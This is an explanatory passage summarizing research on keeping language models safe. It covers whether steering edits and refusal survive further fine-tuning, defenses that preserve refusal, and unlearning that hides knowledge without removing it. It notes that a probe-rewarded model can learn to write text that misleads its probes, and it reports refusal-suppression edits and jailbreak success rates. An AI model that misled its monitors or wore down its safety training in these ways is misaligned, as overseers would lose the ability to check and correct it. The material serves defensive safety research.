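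In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach Gemma-3-12B to retract or correct its own false claims. The probes that set the reward read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so the trained model couldn't earn a better reward by changing its own activations. It could still learn to write text that misled the probes. The full system cut hallucination by 58%. Only 10 points of that came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place, and the rest came from corrections made while probes monitored its answers.

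Wehner and Fritz chose toxicity because a text classifier can check whether it has really fallen. Deception is harder to check. The heater developer can count missing recalls, but if she trains against a deception probe and its reading falls, she can't check whether deception fell too by counting lies she doesn't know to look for.

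## Does control survive later fine-tuning?

Suppose a chain of hardware stores licenses the heater company's model and trains it further on its own customer emails. The heater company's developer had made the model honest. The stores' training may undo that even though they don't want it to, and the risk depends partly on the level at which she intervened.

Written instructions, steering vectors and filters are separate from the model's weights, so she can apply them again after the stores fine-tune the model, but the stores can also leave them out. A change to the weights is harder for the stores to leave out, but their fine-tuning can more easily overwrite it.

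### Building a concept edit into the weights

Some concept-level edits can work either way. Suppose the developer wants to strengthen a direction d, of length 1, in proportion to how strongly the model already represents it:

h′ = h + a·d(d·h)

A layer computes what it writes to the residual stream by multiplying its inputs by a weight matrix W. Replacing W with

W′ = W + a·ddᵀW

has the same effect on whatever that layer writes, and nobody has to apply anything when the model runs. The ordinary steering formula doesn't fold into W like this, because it adds the same vector whatever the inputs are. The built-in version has its own limit, which is that it can't strengthen a concept that the layers never write.

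In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) built two edits into five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One edit made answers shorter, and the other suppressed refusal. They then trained the edited models further on ordinary data not chosen to counteract the edits.

To measure how much of the brevity edit survived, they used

preservation = (length before edit − length after training) / (length before edit − length after edit)

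A score of 1 means the whole effect survived, and 0 means answers returned to their old length. On average, answers had 107.8 tokens before the edit, 60.7 after it, and 68.6 after supervised fine-tuning. By these averages, 39.2 tokens of the 47.1-token reduction survived, which gives a score of 0.83. Glass and colleagues report 0.73 because they score each model separately and then average the scores. All the test prompts asked for a very brief summary, so the edit only had to make short answers shorter.

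| Glass and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning | Tokens before edit | After edit | After training | Preservation, brevity | Preservation, refusal edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 1.18 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3-8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 1.22 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | −0.03 | −0.04 |

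The refusal edit survived less well. The models refused 90% of harmful requests before the edit, 6% after it and 61% after supervised fine-tuning, and the edit lost an average of 69% of its effect. After reinforcement learning on a different dataset, they refused 7%, and the edit lost 2% of its effect.

Glass and colleagues attribute this difference to how strongly the training worked against the edit. About one in a thousand of the supervised examples was a refusal, and the model learned to copy these. The reinforcement learning data included harmful requests but no example refusals, and the model only received a low reward for complying. The two setups also differed in data and settings, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning is generally less likely to undo an edit.

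The training data can't be the whole explanation, though. The supervised examples contained little that directly contradicted brevity, yet SOLAR's answers fully returned to their original length. Both edits weakened most in SOLAR and Qwen, so edits apparently persist better in some models than in others.

### How behavior can return while the edit stays

Glass and colleagues checked the weights and found that training can restore most of a behavior while barely reversing the edit. On average, 0.4% of the original strength along the edited direction came back. For the refusal edit after supervised fine-tuning, the figure was 1.0%, although most of the behavior had returned. Training changed the weights along the edited direction about three times as much as along random directions, but this change was almost at a right angle to the one that would have undone the edit.

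The earlier model, which refuses when two readings add up to more than 3, shows how this can happen. Suppose a dangerous request gives (3, 1), which totals 4, so the model refuses. An edit that removes the first reading leaves (0, 1), and the model no longer refuses. If further training then makes the second reading four times as strong, the same request gives (0, 4), and the model refuses again. The first reading is still zero, so anyone who inspected only the edit would conclude it was still working.

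Glass and colleagues did not trace which route their models took. They suspect the old direction no longer controls the recovered behavior, in which case applying the same edit again would do little, but they did not test this. They advise retesting the behavior after every round of training, because finding the edit in the weights does not show how the model behaves.

The behavior that returned in this study was refusal, which the models' developers had built in deliberately. A safety edit usually suppresses an unwanted behavior instead. If the developer builds in an edit against misleading answers, and one in a thousand of the stores' emails misleads a customer, the misleading answers might return the same way. This extrapolates from one behavior, and Glass and colleagues didn't vary the share of opposing examples to see how large it must be to bring a behavior back.

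They also did not compare concept edits with training on outputs. To find out whether concept edits last longer than ordinary fine-tuning, they would have had to fine-tune the same models to be brief and then give them the same further training.

### Harmless training can wear down refusal

In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (September 2026), Guo, Chen and colleagues tested how well refusal learned from training on outputs survives later fine-tuning. They fine-tuned chat models on ordinary instructions and answers with no harmful content. After 100 examples, the share of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. The table also shows results for LoRA, which trains only a small add-on, and for models first trained on about 10,000 additional refusals.

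| Harmful requests answered | Before | All weights, 100 examples | All weights, 5,000 | LoRA, 100 | LoRA, 5,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, extra refusals | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, extra refusals | 0% | 67.5% | 57.6% | 2.5% | 16.7% |

Examples that conflict with safety training make the damage from fine-tuning worse, but they aren't needed to cause it. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on the 100 examples that conflicted least with its safety training, and it still answered more than half of the harmful requests. This result counts against the popular explanation that the damage comes from a few unusual examples that pull directly against the safety training.

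They propose instead that safety training mostly teaches a model to link its recognition of harm to a refusal, and that this link is fragile. After the 100 examples, the signal for refusing still grew through the later layers, but the signal for complying grew earlier and ended higher. They also measured how sensitive the probability of a refusal is to small changes in the weights. In part of the final layer, this sensitivity rose by a factor of 11.2, compared with 1.2 for correct answers to science questions.

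One of their experiments is weaker evidence than they take it to be that the final layer is responsible. Copying the original model's final-layer activation into the damaged model restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. But the model computes its next word almost directly from that activation, so copying it would restore the old answer wherever the damage had happened.

The speed of recovery is better evidence that something survives. Ten safety examples brought harmful answers back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Starting each reply with a refusal phrase also cut harmful answers, from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama model with extra refusals, as one would expect if its safety training mostly affects the first few tokens. A model that could no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones would probably need more than ten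 examples to relearn the difference, though the safety examples may only have taught the fine-tuned model to refuse more of everything.

The most dramatic figures come from training all the weights, which also damaged the model's general abilities. Llama's score on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 68.6% to 55.0% when all its weights were trained on those 100 examples, but only to 68.2% with LoRA. Wang and colleagues, who identified 50 safety-related tokens, fine-tuned the same Qwen model with LoRA on 5,000 harmless news items. Its rate of harmful answers rose only from 7% to 8%, much like the LoRA result in the table. So harmless fine-tuning doesn't always ruin refusal, and the damage depends heavily on the model and the training method.

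The contents of the data may matter as much. Glass and colleagues trained all the weights of their unedited models on the dataset in which one example in a thousand was a refusal, and average refusal rose slightly, from 90% to 94%. They used different requests and training settings from Guo and colleagues, so the results are only loosely comparable. Still, this result and the quick recoveries suggest that the developer should ask the stores to mix a few refusals into their emails before trying anything more elaborate.

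### Protecting refusal during training

A developer who runs the fine-tuning herself, as a company does when it offers customization as a service, can restrict what the training changes. She can choose the level of abstraction for these restrictions, as she can for the original intervention.

The bottom-up approach is to find the part of the network that carries refusal and freeze it. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (October 2026), Lee, Lee and colleagues tried this with whole layers, which are much coarser units than neurons. They started with models that had stopped refusing after training on harmful examples. Copying in the original model's activations at a single layer restored refusal if the layer was deep enough, which in Llama-3.1-8B meant about layer 15 of 32 or later. They then froze every layer up to slightly beyond that point and repeated the training.

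With 100 harmful examples, freezing failed to preserve refusal in any of the six models. In the Llama model with frozen layers, the damage had moved, and copying in activations now restored refusal only from layer 27 or 28. The researchers had correctly found a place from which refusal could be recovered, but training could damage it elsewhere.

Freezing did help when harmful examples were rare. Llama still refused at close to its normal rate after fine-tuning on five harmful examples, but not after 25. When harmful examples made up 5% of a mostly harmless dataset, it refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests, but at 15% it refused only 8% to 14%. Freezing would therefore help protect a customer whose data accidentally contains a few harmful examples, but someone could defeat it by deliberately using a higher proportion.

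At the concept level, Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, protect a small set of refusal directions. They leave the model's weights frozen and train added modules that edit its activations, with the loss

task loss + λ · average of ‖P(h′ − h)‖²

Here h′ − h is the change a module makes, and P keeps only the part along the refusal directions. The modules can therefore alter the activations freely in any other direction. After training on harmless math problems, Llama-3.1-8B answered 3.5% to 5% of harmful requests, depending on the benchmark, compared with 34% to 39% after LoRA. Its math accuracy was 79.3%, slightly below LoRA's 81.0%. Results for medical questions and general instructions were similar.

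That comparison changes two things, since LoRA has neither the added modules nor the penalty. A separate experiment varied only the penalty's strength, λ. The model answered 41% of harmful requests with no penalty and 7% with the strongest, so the protection came mainly from preserving the directions. The penalty also lowered task performance from 78.1% to 74.9%.

Wang and colleagues' method, PACT, works at the output level. It penalizes changes from the original model in the probabilities of their 50 safety-related tokens and leaves other tokens mostly free to change. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on math problems, with harmful examples making up a tenth of the data. On the HarmBench test, the model answered 94.5% of harmful requests after plain fine-tuning and 29.5% with PACT, while its math accuracy hardly differed (81.7% and 80.9%).

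PACT's benefit came more from changing the original model's input when computing the target probabilities than from choosing which tokens to penalize. In a test on news data, limiting the penalty to 50 tokens instead of the whole vocabulary lowered harmful answers only from 73% to 69%, and giving the most important tokens more weight lowered them to 51.5%. Changing the input lowered them to 10.5%. In a harmful training example, the answer has already begun to comply, so even a safe model gives a refusal low probability. PACT therefore also computes the original model's probabilities without the user's request and blends them into the target.

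The next table shows the three methods side by side for one model. It can't be used to rank them because their training data and tests differed.

| Protection for Llama-3.1-8B | Further training | Harmful answers without it | Harmful answers with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen layers (Lee and colleagues) | 100 harmful examples | 94–98% | 89–92% |
| Preserved refusal directions (Asif and Amiri) | Harmless math problems | 34–39% | 3.5–5% |
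| Preserved refusal directions (Asif and Amiri) | 10 harmful examples | 69–75% | 0.9–2% |
| Constrained tokens (Wang and colleagues) | Math problems, a tenth of the data harmful | 87% | 0% |

Both the concept-level and the output-level method worked well here. Both hold a result steady, either the refusal signal or the refusal words, and leave the rest of the network free to change. Freezing layers instead holds part of the network steady, and the training worked through other parts. But Lee and colleagues tested their defense against people who knew about it, and a method that hasn't been tested that way may look stronger than it is. All three methods also depend on whoever does the training to apply them, so they don't protect the heater company once the stores have the weights and train the model themselves.

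### Does an old direction fit the new model?

If refusal has already eroded, the developer could try to restore it with the direction she found before the fine-tuning. This works only if that direction still represents refusal in the fine-tuned model.

Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, tested this on five published models that other groups had made by fine-tuning Llama 2 or Gemma 2 on medical, legal or financial text. They took the refusal direction r from the original chat model and built it into the fine-tuned model's weights. The result is a kind of steering that adjusts its own strength:

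h′ = h + α(r·Πh)r

Here h is the output that the edited part of the layer would have produced without the edit, and Π keeps only the component of h that is most active on harmful requests. That component should be small for harmless requests, so the edit should barely affect them.

The old direction worked in the new models, though better in some than in others. The Gemma model for finance had answered 71.8% of harmful financial requests, and the edit cut this to 7.0%. The edit also cut one automated jailbreak's success rate from 66% to 1% in that model, but only from 62% to 47% in the Llama model for finance. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by an average of 0.2 percentage points, compared with 94 points for simply adding a refusal vector. These requests weren't chosen to sound alarming, so they are an easy test of over-refusal.

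For the medical Llama model, Chhabra and colleagues also computed a fresh refusal direction from the fine-tuned model, but it worked less well than the old one. The automated jailbreak succeeded 31% of the time without any repair, 25% with the fresh direction and 4% with the old one, applied at the same layer. The old direction responded much more selectively to harmful requests at the last token before the reply, where the model starts to form its answer. Glass and colleagues recommend steering at run time where possible because a developer can recompute the vector after training. The Chhabra result is one comparison in one model, but it gives developers a reason to keep their old vectors and test them against new ones.

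Lee and colleagues had less success in a harder case, where Llama-3.1-8B was trained on harmful examples. Putting the original refusal direction back into the model's activations restored little refusal, but copying in the complete activations did restore it. Training on harmful examples may do damage that a single direction can't repair, or Llama 3.1 may differ from the older models that Chhabra and colleagues used.

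Fine-tuning can also make a detector's cutoff unreliable. Lee and colleagues trained a probe to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in each original model, then applied it unchanged after the harmful training. It still ranked the requests fairly well, scoring 0.75 to 0.995 where guessing would give 0.5. But with its original cutoff, it was at most 60% accurate in 49 of 72 tests. For example, if harmful requests give a reading of 6 and harmless ones 2, a cutoff of 4 separates them. If training then lowers every reading by 3, harmful requests still score higher, but the probe flags none of them.

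Base models that had never had safety training separated the two kinds of request almost as well, so the good ranking doesn't mean that the safety training survived, either. Models seem to learn which requests are harmful during pretraining, while safety training teaches them how to respond to those requests.

Sparse features can also survive fine-tuning. OpenAI's persona features came from an autoencoder trained on GPT-4o before the harmful fine-tuning, yet turning them down still improved the fine-tuned models. But the return of misalignment in the BLOCK-EM experiments suggests that a feature can keep its meaning after fine-tuning and still stop controlling the behavior, much like the edits that Glass and colleagues found intact in the weights.

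### Hidden knowledge and removed knowledge

A model that refuses to share knowledge still has it. For some hazardous subjects, developers would rather the model didn't have the knowledge at all. Methods for removing it after training are called machine unlearning.

A model that has lost a piece of knowledge can give the same answers in an ordinary test as one that has learned not to express it. Later training can reveal the difference, because training on unrelated data shouldn't bring back knowledge that is gone. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Doshi and Stickland in which ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated data restored knowledge that several unlearning methods were meant to remove. Those methods had changed weights that the model also uses for other things, and had apparently hidden at least part of the knowledge.

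Unlearning methods also intervene at different levels. Early ones penalized answers that contained the unwanted knowledge, according to *TULIP* (2026), and newer ones change the model's internal representations to try to remove the knowledge itself. *TULIP* distinguishes the layers where an answer forms from the later layers that turn it into words, and argues that unlearning should disrupt only the first step. A method that blocks only the second step would leave the answer inside the model.

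However, intervening on representations doesn't guarantee that the knowledge is removed. RMU, one of the best-known representation-level methods, pushes the activations for hazardous text in a random direction, and *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* lists it among the methods whose effects don't survive later training. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) conjectures that existing methods in general suppress sensitive outputs while the hidden representations keep the knowledge. *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) likewise cites work in which some methods changed a model's behavior but left much of the internal trace of the knowledge intact.

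*Neuralyzing the Trace* also tested edits to sparse features and found that standard ones were poorly selective, because removing the features linked to the unwanted knowledge did almost as much damage to the knowledge the model should keep. In a controlled test of forgetting particular authors, training the features specifically to separate the two kinds of knowledge made the edits more selective.

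Planning for removal before training begins may be more reliable. Anthropic trained a model with a separate module for each of four subjects, including virology and cybersecurity. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering that subject out of the training data, both in removing the ability and in resisting attempts to train it back in, and it didn't harm general performance. But this design requires training a model from scratch, so it can't fix a finished one. Developers also need to know which training texts belong to the subject, which is easier for virology than for misleading customers.
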